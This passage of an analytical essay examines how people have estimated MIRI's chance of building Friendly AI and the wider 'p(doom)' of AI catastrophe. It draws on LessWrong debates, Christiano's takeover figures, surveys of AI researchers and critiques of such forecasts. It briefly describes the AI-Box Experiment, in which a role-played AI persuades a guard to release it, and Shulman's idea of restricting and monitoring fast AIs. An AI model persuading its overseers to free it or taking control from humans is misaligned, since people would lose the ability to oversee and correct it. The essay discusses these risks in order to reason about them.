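Multifoliaterose based his low opinion on an outside view. In his own field, he could think of only two people in about seventy years who had produced something memorable without a doctorate in mathematics or a related subject, and Yudkowsky had no doctorate. He also compared the Institute to an imaginary one founded in the 1800s to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, whose members would have had very little chance of contributing decisively to the proof.

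Commenters answered that people without doctorates had done well in software. One proposed a different reference class, "people who had publicly declared an intention to build a Friendly AI", which had fewer than a thousand members. Multifoliaterose thought this class was better than his own but would grow quickly once general AI was within reach. He also doubted that a company like IBM would recruit Yudkowsky from it. The reference class problem is again present, and especially bad here. Classing Yudkowsky with amateur mathematicians gave a chance close to zero, classing him with declared builders of Friendly AI gave a respectable one, and there was no record of either group building a superhuman AI.

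A researcher who had attended an Institute workshop checked whether Multifoliaterose's numbers were consistent. Multifoliaterose had said that the chance would rise to about one in a million if Yudkowsky showed a strong ability to attract and work with collaborators, including elite academics. Together with the one in a billion, this implied at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that Yudkowsky would ever show that ability. That seemed much too low, since he already had a close collaborator and the Institute had attracted many visiting fellows. Multifoliaterose reconsidered and decided that the one in a million had been "way too high". The check had exposed a problem without identifying which number was wrong, and he changed the one that didn't affect his conclusion.

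It was also unclear what the one-in-a-billion figure measured. A commenter pointed out that on one reading the probability was 1, because Yudkowsky was already the Institute's main researcher. The commenter asked Multifoliaterose to split the figure into the chance that anyone creates Friendly AI, the chance that the Institute contributed if so, and the chance that Yudkowsky contributed if the Institute did. This was a good request, because people could say "one in a billion" for different reasons. Some might think Friendly AI is almost impossible, while others might think Yudkowsky is the wrong man for it, and only the second group has a reason to fund a different team.

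By October Multifoliaterose had reworded the claim to be about whether Yudkowsky and at most a dozen others would succeed in building a Friendly AI on their own, which makes it a project success probability. When someone asked for an updated estimate, he doubted that a number would be worth much, because people are especially bad at assigning "small and unstable probabilities". His questioner complained that he was avoiding the main issue of whether to donate. To settle that, the questioner wanted at least the order of magnitude of a dollar's effect on the chances of Friendly AI and of extinction, along with the value of each outcome and of the next best use of the money.

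A commenter called rwallace replied that nobody had the data for this, "not even to ten orders of magnitude". He thought donors only needed to know whether a dollar helped or hurt, and how its effect compared with spending the dollar on something else. Multifoliaterose agreed. This works for a donor choosing between two groups that both study AI, but not for one choosing between AI and malaria, who has to compare a small chance of saving everyone with a good chance of saving a few people. If $5,000 spent on bed nets saves one life, $5,000 spent on AI has to raise humanity's chance of survival by about one in eight billion to do as much good, counting only lives saved among people now alive. The donor needs some idea of whether the true figure is above or below that.

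Yudkowsky gave no figure. Another commenter, wedrifid, said he would expect Yudkowsky to do exactly the same things if Yudkowsky thought his chance of success was 0.5%. That may well be right, and it would explain why Yudkowsky found the number uninteresting. But a donor who thought the chance was 0.5% might act very differently from one who thought it was 20%.

### "Easily larger than 10%"

Yudkowsky was more willing to put a number on the danger. In a 2011 discussion on the mathematical physicist John Baez's blog, he put the risk of badly built AI wiping out humanity at "easily larger than 10%". He said that if the risk were below 1%, he would drop the subject until people had dealt with more likely dangers.

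This figure puts a bound on the probability of survival but doesn't measure the Institute's chance of success. If the risk is 10% and the Institute's work would remove a thousandth of it, the Institute's counterfactual contribution is 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. Someone could accept everything Yudkowsky told Baez's readers and still put that contribution at one in a million.

The 10% also looks like an invented probability, though he used it sensibly. People only had to decide whether the risk was above 1%, not whether it was 10%, 15% or 40%. Similarly, the collider's critics only had to ask whether its risk was below some acceptable limit.

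Yudkowsky wanted a limit of this kind partly because he rejected arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous payoff. In the best-known example, Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, because an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice, however unlikely the reward is. Yudkowsky had also written about a version without infinities, which he called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill a vast number of people if he doesn't get it. If his victim thinks there's a one in 10<sup>20</sup> chance that he's telling the truth, and he threatens 10<sup>30</sup> people, paying him still saves ten billion lives in expectation. If she becomes more skeptical, he can threaten more people.

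Almost everyone agrees that she should keep her money, though it's hard to say what's wrong with the calculation. A fundraiser for Friendly AI could similarly argue that if humanity's future might contain 10<sup>30</sup> lives, a one in 10<sup>20</sup> chance of saving it is worth more than anything a hospital could do. Yudkowsky didn't want anyone to support his work for that reason. He thought the danger was large and that the Institute had a realistic chance of doing something about it.

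A rule against acting on "tiny" probabilities has to define "tiny". Dinosaur-killing asteroids strike about once in 100 million years, yet few people would call it a mugging when an astronomer asks for money to look for them. Her probability is far smaller than 1%, but she can support it by counting craters and asteroids, while the mugger offers only his word. It would make more sense to distrust probabilities that lack evidence than to distrust small ones. That rule would be a bigger problem for Friendly AI, because there was very little evidence for its odds, whether they were large or small.

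### The 2013 thread

In 2013 Peter Hurford, an effective altruist who was comparing charities, posted *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* on LessWrong. He asked what Yudkowsky and others based this estimate on, and what they meant by success.

Yudkowsky answered that success most obviously meant building a Friendly AI, but that he wouldn't count his life wasted if somebody else reused MIRI's work after MIRI had closed, or if later historians found that it had mattered in some other way. He based his estimate on the fact that almost nobody else was trying. He wrote that it's hard to add much to a rope that many people are already pulling, "But this is not a well-tugged rope!" He argued that if Friendly AI were an ordinary mathematics problem of no great importance, people would expect paid researchers to make progress on it. He thought they were assuming that it must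 be hard because it was important.

In response, a commenter called roystgnr pointed out that if nobody else is working on a problem, that is excellent evidence that nobody will make your work redundant by solving it first. It isn't evidence that you can solve it, because a problem nobody has tried could be easy or impossible.

Another commenter, Furcas, said he was pessimistic about success, not about progress. He argued that MIRI had one chance to get Friendly AI right and was racing people who had the easier problem of building an AI without having to make it Friendly. He wrote that getting 80% of the way there would be no use "if we all die first."

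Furcas also noticed that Yudkowsky's rule weakened the case for MIRI. He thought MIRI's chance of success was low, and if he wasn't allowed to multiply that chance by the huge benefit of Friendly AI, he didn't see why he should donate.

People who accept arguments from small probabilities can say that MIRI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and support it anyway. Yudkowsky had rejected such arguments, at least for chances small enough to count as Pascalian, so he needed MIRI's chance to be bigger than that. It may have been. But if it wasn't, he would have had to give up either his objection to those arguments or his case for donations, so other people had good reason to want evidence beyond his confidence.

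One commenter thought the difficulty was smaller than it looked, because Yudkowsky had chances like 0.0001% in mind, not 10%. Another, Rain, had estimated 10%, but admitted he couldn't break the figure down and called it his "butt-number". The prediction he linked to was also about humanity still being around in roughly a hundred years. The commenter gjm pointed out that humanity could survive because superhuman AI is too hard for anyone to build, in which case MIRI might have achieved nothing. MIRI could also stop a dangerous AI, and something else could still kill everyone.

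Someone asked Furcas how likely MIRI was to have been valuable if humanity does get a good future, and he answered that it was certainly more than 10%, and maybe 50%. This was separate from his estimate of the chance of a good future, so he could be very gloomy about the world and still think highly of MIRI. If he put the chance of a good future at 4%, for example, his 50% figure would mean a 2% chance that humanity would survive and MIRI's work would have been valuable.

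Yudkowsky said that if he believed what Furcas seemed to believe, he would donate to MIRI while frantically looking for a way to save his doomed world. Furcas asked why, since everybody would almost certainly fail. Yudkowsky replied that people sometimes do the impossible, and added, "I don't know how to estimate the probability of that."

### Heroic epistemology

To support this, Yudkowsky listed things he had done that people might have thought impossible. In the AI-Box Experiment, he had played an imprisoned AI and tried to talk a human guard into releasing it. He had also written a very popular Harry Potter fan fiction and used it to recruit medalists from the International Mathematical Olympiad. He asked what probability anyone would have given these beforehand, and wrote, "We can work out what the probability of success was after we have succeeded".

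That last remark can't be right as it stands. A lottery winner doesn't learn that her ticket had a good chance.

Yudkowsky called his general approach "heroic epistemology", though he thought "antiantiheroic epistemology" might be a better name. He opposed people who find a reference class in which nearly everyone fails and conclude that it's immodest to expect to do better. He thought they were asking the wrong question, though he didn't claim to know that he would do better. He thought people should mostly concentrate on the problem itself, which is how they learn more and notice opportunities.

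Yudkowsky reasoned from how big projects go. By the time people get anywhere, he said, their plans have changed, different parts have turned out to be slow than they expected, and they have had unexpected good and bad luck. They don't succeed by the route they foresaw, but they would never have found the real route if they hadn't been working on the hardest part of the problem. He imagined winning by some route X after years of advocating route Y. Shulman could then say that he had been right about Y, and Yudkowsky would answer that he would never have found X if he had taken Shulman's advice and stopped.

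Instead of estimating a probability, he asked whether there was a better way to attack the hardest part of the problem, and whether there was a better course of action that didn't rely on someone else performing a miracle. He still accepted that people should maximize expected utility, meaning the value of each outcome weighted by its probability, but he thought asking these questions was a more reliable way to do it than trying to calculate the answer. He also said that donors could use the "relative plausibility" of different plans and didn't need absolute numbers.

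This is good advice for choosing how to work on a problem. A doctor looking for a cure for a rare cancer will get more from thinking about the cancer than from recalculating her odds every morning. It's worse advice for choosing which problem to work on or when to give up, since "stay engaged and something may turn up" applies equally well to a hopeless project like alchemy. People need at least a rough idea of the odds to tell promising projects from hopeless ones.

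### Shulman's outside view

Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, pressed this point hardest. Yudkowsky had said he knew of no fair rule for dismissing long shots that wouldn't also have ruled out Google and Apple. Shulman answered that a model combining start-up statistics with the judgment of leading investors wouldn't have ruled out either company. He thought it would have given the young Apple a medium chance of a pretty nice success, and between a 1 in 100 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an enormous one.

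Somebody young and enthusiastic might well accept those odds, which are also compatible with Apple's success. If a thousand new companies each have a 1 in 500 chance of becoming giants, about two of them will, and a forecaster who gave every founder those odds made no mistake. Shulman said that Yudkowsky had picked his examples after the fact, just as a person can cite the scientists who wrongly called something impossible and omit the ones who were right. Founders, including successful ones, are often overconfident, and many who succeed once fail at their second attempt.

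Shulman also reviewed Yudkowsky's record. He didn't remember Yudkowsky predicting that the Harry Potter story would be popular until it was clear that people wanted it. Yudkowsky had tried several other ways of reaching people, including a book on rationality, and by Shulman's account most of them had wasted time and money. Older failures included the programming language Flare. Someone who makes five attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 41% chance that at least one will work, so one striking success among several attempts isn't very surprising.

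Yudkowsky thought Shulman was explaining his successes away in hindsight. He asked Shulman to name the first goal he was so sure Yudkowsky couldn't achieve that a success would change his mind about how to reason. He argued that if a theory strongly rules something out and it happens anyway, the theory's believers have to give up a lot. This was a fair challenge, meant to turn the dispute into a prediction they could check.

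Shulman and Yudkowsky were both willing to be tested in principle, but they never agreed on a test because they disagreed too much about what would count as evidence. Shulman said he would stop complaining if a small MIRI team made two advances in AI as big as Judea Pearl's work on causal networks, which had changed how computers reason about cause and effect. Yudkowsky answered that MIRI shouldn't release advances like that to the world, and that much less should be enough to get it funded. Shulman then suggested having independent AI experts compare the output of MIRI's workshops with other people's research, without knowing whose work was whose. Yudkowsky thought academics were terrible judges of anything without overwhelming evidence behind it. Shulman asked for a list of what MIRI planned to do over the next one, three and five years, so that he could pick something from it.

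A reader who had followed Yudkowsky since his days on the Extropians list took a middle position. When someone does something that seemed impossible, people should think him more likely to do other things of similar difficulty that use similar skills, but they shouldn't conclude that he'll solve a much harder problem in a different field. For example, an unlikely best seller is evidence that its writer might produce another, but only slight evidence that she can prove a great theorem.

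Shulman thought the 10% figure under discussion required many things to be true at once. General AI had to be close enough for MIRI to be relevant, Friendliness had to be hard enough for other researchers to fail at it but easy enough for MIRI to succeed, and governments and companies had to respond badly to the warning signs. He noticed that Yudkowsky's opinions on nearly all these questions implied a larger role for MIRI, while other people's opinions were more mixed. Six independent conditions would each need to be about 68% likely for their combined probability to reach 10%. If each were 50% likely, the combined probability would be under 2%.

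Shulman particularly doubted that humanity was doomed without MIRI. If 10 to 50 people could make AI safe in less than 50 years, he argued, then 100 to 500 AIs that were only slightly smarter than people, but ran 1,200 times faster, should manage it in less than a month. People could restrict and monitor the AIs during that time. The computer engineer Wei Dai answered that nobody could properly supervise fifty years of research in a month, and that such AIs might be far better at improving AI than at the philosophy he thought Friendliness required. But if Shulman was right even part of the time, humanity had a decent chance of surviving without MIRI, so MIRI's work was less likely to decide the outcome.

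### Much less than 10%

Shulman thought MIRI's existence had reduced the risk to humanity, and he was glad that Yudkowsky had done his work. He did not conclude that people should stop funding MIRI, and he rejected the idea that it needed a medium chance of saving the world to be worthwhile. He pointed out that most laboratories working on a malaria vaccine won't invent one and that most political activists won't swing an election.

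He gave some figures to show how small a chance of success would be worth paying for. The world produced about $80 trillion a year, so a 10% chance of preventing an existential catastrophe would be worth trillions. Governments had spent more than $100 million on asteroids, even though one like the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs hits only about once in 100 million years. If that money had removed the danger for a century, it would have reduced the chance of extinction by one in a million. At the same price, a 10% reduction is worth $10 trillion, and a charity that spends $2 million a year only has to reduce the risk by one in 50 million each year to justify its spending. Even Multifoliaterose's one in a billion would be worth $100,000.

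The amount governments have spent on one kind of safety doesn't prove that it was good value. And since nobody can tell a one in 50 million contribution from none, almost any charity with a story about extinction could claim to pass, which brings back the problem of Pascal's mugging. Shulman's argument is strongest for contributions of perhaps one in a thousand or one in 10,000, which are well below 10% but large enough for people to debate with some hope of agreeing.

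A commenter called shminux imagined a rich sponsor who would donate if independent experts agreed that MIRI had at least a few percent chance of reducing the danger. Shulman took this to mean a few percent chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, and said that no fairly chosen panel would agree. He added that if a credible panel did agree, MIRI could raise billions from Bill Gates, Warren Buffett or a national government.

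Shulman also thought that everyone's efforts to reduce AI risk, taken together over time, had a "small-to-medium probability" of making an astronomical difference, and that MIRI's share had to be far smaller. This distinction offers a way around the problem Furcas raised. If MIRI does have a 5% chance of saving humanity and will spend $20 million in its lifetime, a $100 donation has about a one in four million chance of making the difference. A rule against tiny probabilities would forbid nearly all donations if it applied to each one separately, so it has to apply to something bigger, such as the whole effort to make AI safe. Yudkowsky could then have admitted that MIRI's own chance was small and still told donors that they were contributing to something with a good chance of working.

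### A question that makes people look arrogant

During the argument, Shulman said that when people had asked Yudkowsky about his odds in the past, he had answered that he needed to believe in success to be motivated and do productive work. "This does not sound like something I would ever say", Yudkowsky wrote, "Ever, even at age 16." He asked whether there was any way to check. Shulman named two conversations and said that Anna Salamon, one of the designers of The Uncertain Future, had been at both, and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI at one. Muehlhauser couldn't recall Yudkowsky ever saying such a thing.

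Yudkowsky emailed Salamon and then asked her to post her reply. She wrote back that she had never heard him endorse holding a false belief, but she remembered him mentioning several times that it would be hard to do top research on problems like Friendly AI while estimating a 1% chance of success. She also wrote that he had avoided giving probabilities "in a lot of contexts" and had sometimes discouraged others from discussing them. He had seemed a bit upset in one conversation in New York, though she gave him credit for noticing this and trying to correct for it. She warned that she might have misinterpreted him, and admitted she had been a bit afraid that raising the subject would disturb his motivation.

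Her account is milder than Shulman's, and nobody could settle whose memory was right. Shulman later explained that he was bothered that questions about probability had led to answers about state of mind. He hadn't meant that Yudkowsky would openly endorse a contradiction.

It can be reasonable not to think about one's odds. A novelist may write better if she doesn't dwell on how few first novels find a publisher. But if she asks her sister for a loan to finish the book, her sister should look up the figures. Yudkowsky was in both situations, since he had to do the research and MIRI had to raise the money for it.

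Yudkowsky explained that the topic annoyed him because it was "all wasted motion" and because "the question sets up a trap that forces you into appearing arrogant". He thought it was perfectly reasonable to say "Screw all this", go ahead with the work, and let other people debate the probabilities afterward.

Yudkowsky was right about the trap, because someone who says he has a 20% chance of saving the world sounds deluded even if he has excellent reasons. One commenter agreed that it was a pity people couldn't publicly claim to be exceptional when the evidence supported it, since this made honest conversation harder, but added that estimates were useful to people choosing between several ways of reducing AI risk. Yudkowsky had also partly created the trap himself. Most people in his position could escape it by giving a low number, but a very low one would have conflicted with his rule about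 tiny probabilities.

The conversation improved when Shulman described a specific choice. He asked whether, in 1960, it would have been better to have ten smart people working on Friendly AI until 1980, or a billion dollars, a large movement and several research teams starting in 1990. Yudkowsky said he would rather have both, and asked whether MIRI should now be diverting money to anything else. Shulman, who had just spent a month with effective altruists in England, listed options that donors there were considering, such as funding groups that were building the movement, paying for research comparing different causes, or putting the money in a fund and waiting for better opportunities.

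Yudkowsky replied that his brain put this in "a completely different category". He asked Shulman and Hurford to always mention when a concrete alternative depended on the debate, because he would then be much less likely to hear it as an annoying objection. That seems like a good rule for anyone who asks for odds. His reply also weakens his complaint that the question was wasted motion, since Hurford was facing such a choice when he asked it.

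### Wei Dai's reply

Wei Dai had no objection to multiplying small probabilities and said he did not understand heroic epistemology. He observed that both seemed to lead to supporting MIRI. A person who multiplied small probabilities could support it for its small chance of an enormous benefit, and a person who refused to could support it because they thought its chance was medium. But the first argument works only if the research does no harm, and he thought it might do harm. MIRI's mathematics could help other people build AI sooner, and a team trying to build a Friendly AI could make a mistake and create a dangerous one.

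To illustrate his point, suppose MIRI's research raises humanity's chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points through its possible success, but lowers it by 0.2 points by speeding everyone else up. The research then does more harm than good however large the future is, because the size of the future multiplies the harm as well as the benefit. If the benefit were ten percentage points, a harm of 0.2 would hardly matter. So someone who concedes that the benefit is small has to consider the harm much more carefully.

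Wei Dai was also "really worried" that Yudkowsky was justifying what he was already doing with a new theory of knowledge that few people had examined or even understood. Dai wrote that most new ideas are wrong and that people should be especially suspicious of their own. Yudkowsky objected that he was a reactionary, not an innovator, and that the new idea was that people should let the world burn because they lacked a "hero license".

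Yudkowsky was unconvinced that anyone could reasonably expect MIRI's work to do more harm than good. He thought MIRI should mostly keep secret whatever might speed up AI, and he couldn't see how a planet would survive unless somebody did MIRI's job. Wei Dai doubted that MIRI could keep such secrets, because defending information takes far more resources than stealing it. He added that every researcher building general AI was equally unconvinced that their own work was harmful, so Yudkowsky's confidence on this point shouldn't reassure anyone else.

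## Answers to the p(doom) question, and the reasons for refusing it

In 2013 people asked Yudkowsky how likely MIRI was to succeed. AI researchers, officials and podcast guests are now asked "What's your p(doom)?", meaning how likely they think AI is to lead to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The question covers AI built by anyone, so a donor can't use the answer to work out any one project's chance of success.

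People's answers run from below 3% to above 99%. In *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times reporter recalled that when they first met, Yudkowsky put the reporter's chance of being killed by AI at 99.5%. In October 2023 Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, posted that the estimate of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was 10–25%. Answers can also change quickly. The economist Noah Smith returned to Doom Debates to explain "a major update" to his p(doom).

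Most of these probabilities are invented, and some people say so. Carl Feynman, who told Shapira 43%, said he had picked a "very imprecise 50% based on feels" and then moved it a few points whenever the news made him more or less worried. His estimate had been in the 70s and was now 41%. He thought the adjustments were easier to defend than the starting point. That seems right, but the starting point still matters a lot. Someone who started at 5% and reacted the same way to the same news would now be at about 3.5%.

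In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Liam Robins (2025) tried to state every assumption so that readers could challenge it. He gave probabilities to eleven claims, such as that human-level AI isn't coming soon, and calculated a p(doom) of about 37.5% from them. He felt this was far too high, so he lowered it to account for biases and factors outside the model. In a sequel, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, he recalled the lowered figure as 3.38%, not the 2.76% in the earlier title. Going from 37.5% to 3.38% divides the odds by about 17, so his judgment from outside the model affected the result more than the title suggests. Still, readers could see that judgment and argue with it, which they couldn't have done if he had only said "about 3%".

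### Which catastrophe, and by when

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, gave several answers to the p(doom) question in 2023 because he thought people were asking different questions. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* lists his answers.

| Outcome | Probability | How it adds up |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% from AI that humans build, 7% from later AI that AI builds |
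| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of an AI takeover, 9% from other causes, such as more destructive wars |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from takeover, 9% from other mass deaths, 15% from other mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia |

A journalist could accurately report Paul Christiano's p(doom) as 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on the outcome. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance of a takeover that kills most people. He also gave a 20% chance that most people die, from any cause, within ten years of building powerful AI, by which he meant AI that makes human labor obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future in that period. On his figures, only half of AI takeovers kill most people within ten years, and more than half of the ruined futures leave most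 people alive.

Christiano's 20% chance of mass death covers the ten years after powerful AI arrives, so a forecast for a given calendar year also depends on when it arrives. If powerful AI had an even chance of arriving by 2040 and no chance of arriving in the following decade, his estimate would imply a 10% chance of mass death by 2050.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave Shapira numbers for both doom and extinction, which one listener reported as about 12% for doom and at least 9% for extinction by 2050. Christiano's 46% is nearly four times Buterin's 12%. But Christiano's 20% for most people dying is only about twice Buterin's 9%, even though Buterin's figure has a deadline and requires everybody to die.

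An answer also depends on what people do about the danger. Christiano's figures assume that people will try to prevent a disaster. He said that if nobody made any effort to avoid a takeover, his 15% estimate for a takeover by AI that humans built would rise to about 50%, though he doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent idea.

Scott Alexander (2026) split up his answer in a similar way in *My AI Opinions*, after someone misinterpreted his views. He thought that, with the current amount of safety work, there was a 20% chance that the first AIs people could not stop would want to eliminate humanity. He put the chance at 50% if companies had worked on safety only as much as normal business incentives encouraged. If humanity survived, he saw a further 30% chance that something else would permanently curtail its potential, such as a regime with abhorrent values. His total for a ruined future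 is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44%. That is almost the same as Christiano's 46%, but many people would quote Alexander's p(doom) as 20%.

Christiano asked readers to treat his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures". He might say 33% one day and 66% the next without learning anything new.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid relying on a few famous people, but their results also depend on how the questions are worded. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their median probability for an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. The median was 9% among those who had thought more about the question.

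AI Impacts ran that survey in 2023 and also gave different respondents different questions about extinction. The median answer was 5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 10% for the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered each version, so no respondent necessarily contradicted themselves, and people favor round numbers, so a few of them can move a median from 5% to 10%. Still, someone quoting the survey could report either figure, depending on which question they chose.

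Answers also varied widely around the medians. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and those who did may have been unusually worried or interested.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think policymakers should ignore such surveys. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they pointed to this problem of non-response and saw no reason why combining many guesses should produce an accurate one. Averaging cancels out errors in different directions, but a bias that most researchers share will remain in the average.

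### "Death with Dignity"

As other people began giving a p(doom), Yudkowsky became much more pessimistic. In "Death with Dignity", posted on 1 April 2022, he recalled working hardest when humanity's chance of survival seemed around 50%. He now thought that even much better efforts by AI companies might not raise it much above zero. He suggested that people stop expecting to win and try to help humanity "die with dignity", by which he meant improving its odds of survival, however low they were.

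He measured dignity in log odds. If *p* is the chance of survival, the log odds are:

log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Doubling the odds of survival adds one bit, whether the probability rises from 50% to 67% or from 0.1% to 0.2%. The first improvement raises the chance of survival by about 17 percentage points and the second by a tenth of a point, so the first saves about 170 times as many lives in expectation. Measuring progress in log odds can therefore keep a researcher motivated when the situation looks hopeless, but a donor who wants to know a project's counterfactual contribution still needs a rough estimate of humanity's starting chance of survival. Yudkowsky used this reasoning when he explained that he had tried hardest near 50% because effort made more difference there.

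He also warned against adopting a hopeful assumption just because everyone is doomed without it. People who do this once tend to do it again when they meet another unpleasant fact. After five assumptions that each have a 20% chance of being true, they are planning for a world that has a 0.03% chance of existing. He thought that if humanity did survive, it would be because people had kept working on the situation as it was and were ready when something unexpectedly went well. He had used a similar argument in 2013 to defend continuing to work on the hardest part of the problem, but by 2022 he no longer expected it to work.

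Because of the date, some readers wondered whether he was joking. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, said that the title and the final question and answer were jokes and the rest was sincere. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, endorsed this explanation. Bensinger added that not everyone at MIRI was so gloomy. In 2021 he had asked people working on AI risk how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The five MIRI researchers who replied gave 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

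MIRI also changed its plans, and in 2024 it expected to put policy and communications ahead of research, because its leaders thought their research had failed and knew of no new direction that looked promising enough. They did not need an exact number to decide this, but the decision depended on how likely they thought the research was to work.

### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares put their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It is a conditional claim with no probability attached. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares said that building superhuman AI soon, with anything like modern methods, would be "a death sentence". Someone could agree with him and still have a low p(doom) because she expected governments to ban it. If she thought superhuman AI had a 20% chance of being built, and a 95% chance of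 killing everyone if it was, her p(doom) would be 19%.

Soares has also made an unconditional claim. RNZ's *Could AI end up killing us?* (2025) reports his view that a child born today is more likely to die from something AI does than to finish high school. If 90% of children who don't die from AI first will finish school, his comparison requires at least a 47% chance that AI kills the child before then. That amounts to a p(doom) for the next eighteen years or so, though he gave no percentage.

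He was less sure of the date. In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), he said that superhuman AI might arrive that year or take ten years, and probably wouldn't take twenty. He thought it was much easier to predict that it would arrive eventually. His view has some support from ordinary life. A doctor can be confident that an untreated disease will kill a patient without knowing the month, although her confidence comes from having seen other patients die of it.

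In December 2025 Lawfare's reviewer called the book's main claim unproven. The reviewer thought it depended on how hard it is to make AI share human goals, whether an AI with other goals could defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. A reader who gives the book a 70% chance of being right on each point, and treats them as independent, should give the whole argument about a 34% chance, which is still an extremely high risk but far below the certainty implied by "everyone dies".

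### Numbers without a sound basis

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments basing policy on p(doom), because governments have to justify burdensome policies to people who disagree with them. A government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, should be able to explain where its estimate of the danger came from, and they argue that nobody can do this for p(doom). They don't object in principle to probabilities for one-off events, or to academics and companies forecasting extinction.

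People usually justify a probability with past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and choosing different records might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor thought none of these helped predict whether people would build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

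A forecaster who lacks past cases can sometimes use a theory instead. Nobody has watched an asteroid destroy a civilization, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often larger ones happen. AI has no equivalent theory. Some people estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain, but even if they are right, that doesn't help estimate the chance that anyone could control it.

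Without cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgment. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the estimates of a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly unworried specialist forecaster differed by a factor of at least 100. Narayanan and Kapoor gave two reasons not to defer to the forecaster with the best record on other questions. First, skill at predicting elections doesn't make someone credible about whether aliens will land next year. Second, ordinary scoring rules barely penalize forecasters for exaggerating tiny risks.

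To show this, they imagined two forecasters who answer separate sets of questions. The first always gives the true probability. The second does too, except that she never goes below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would get a better score under a standard scoring rule, because only one question in a hundred is affected and luck on the others outweighs the difference. They concluded that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

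That conclusion is too strong, because it depends on giving the forecasters different questions and scoring all the answers together. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated long shots. If her odds are right, about five should happen, and there is less than a 1% chance that none will. So if none do, that is good evidence that her odds are too high. But it is hard to find 500 long shots that resemble extinction by AI closely enough for her record on them to count. The argument about track records therefore mostly reduces to the argument about past cases.

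Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argued in a reply, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), that people should replace vague words like "negligible" with numbers and watch how the numbers change, as Anissimov had argued in 2010. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukraine. By 11 February 2022 they had raised it to 70%, while published articles were still contradicting each other. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasts were useful, but the forecasters had plenty of fresh evidence and found out within weeks whether they were right.

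Hickman gave an example in which the size of the change in two people's estimates of extinction risk from AI shows which of them was surprised by an event. One starts at one in a million and the other at 10%. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person had given this a 1% chance and raises her estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. The second had thought it 80% likely and moves only to 10.2%.

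The first person's numbers are inconsistent, though. If she thought the attack had a 1% chance of happening, and extinction a one in a thousand chance if the attack happened, then that route alone gave extinction a one in 100,000 chance, ten times her original estimate for all routes. This supports Hickman's case for using numbers, since the inconsistency would have been very hard to notice if she had changed her answer from "almost impossible" to "very unlikely".

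Shapira was harsher in Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), where he accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. This criticism misses their main point, because a person can have a coherent credence and still have no explanation for it that would satisfy a voter.

Aryeh Englander raised a better objection in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They had written that restricting AI development was unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, and Englander asked how they could be confident of that if the risk was so hard to estimate. People can sometimes tell that a policy will raise a risk without knowing how big the risk is, but they need evidence for that too. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, so they discussed why forecasters might exaggerate the danger but not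 why they might underestimate it. This rule is reasonable for protecting people's freedom but a poor way to find out how dangerous AI is, and a government that waits for proof is also making a choice about the risk.

### Beliefs that aren't single numbers

Vaden Masrani, a machine learning researcher, rejects the idea that people need credences at all. Masrani (2021), in *The Credence Assumption*, answered those who say that anyone without credences is open to a Dutch book. He argued that they rely on a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox, which says that any measure of belief must work like a probability, given three assumptions:

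- A belief has a strength, which is a single real number.
- The strength of a belief that a claim is false depends only on the strength of the belief that it is true.
- The strength of a belief in "P and Q" depends only on the strength of the belief in Q and of the belief in P given Q.

Masrani rejects the first assumption and points out that no law of nature requires it. The assumption implies that people can compare how likely any two claims are, but someone might have no idea whether AI is more likely to wipe out humanity than Brazil is to win the next two World Cups.

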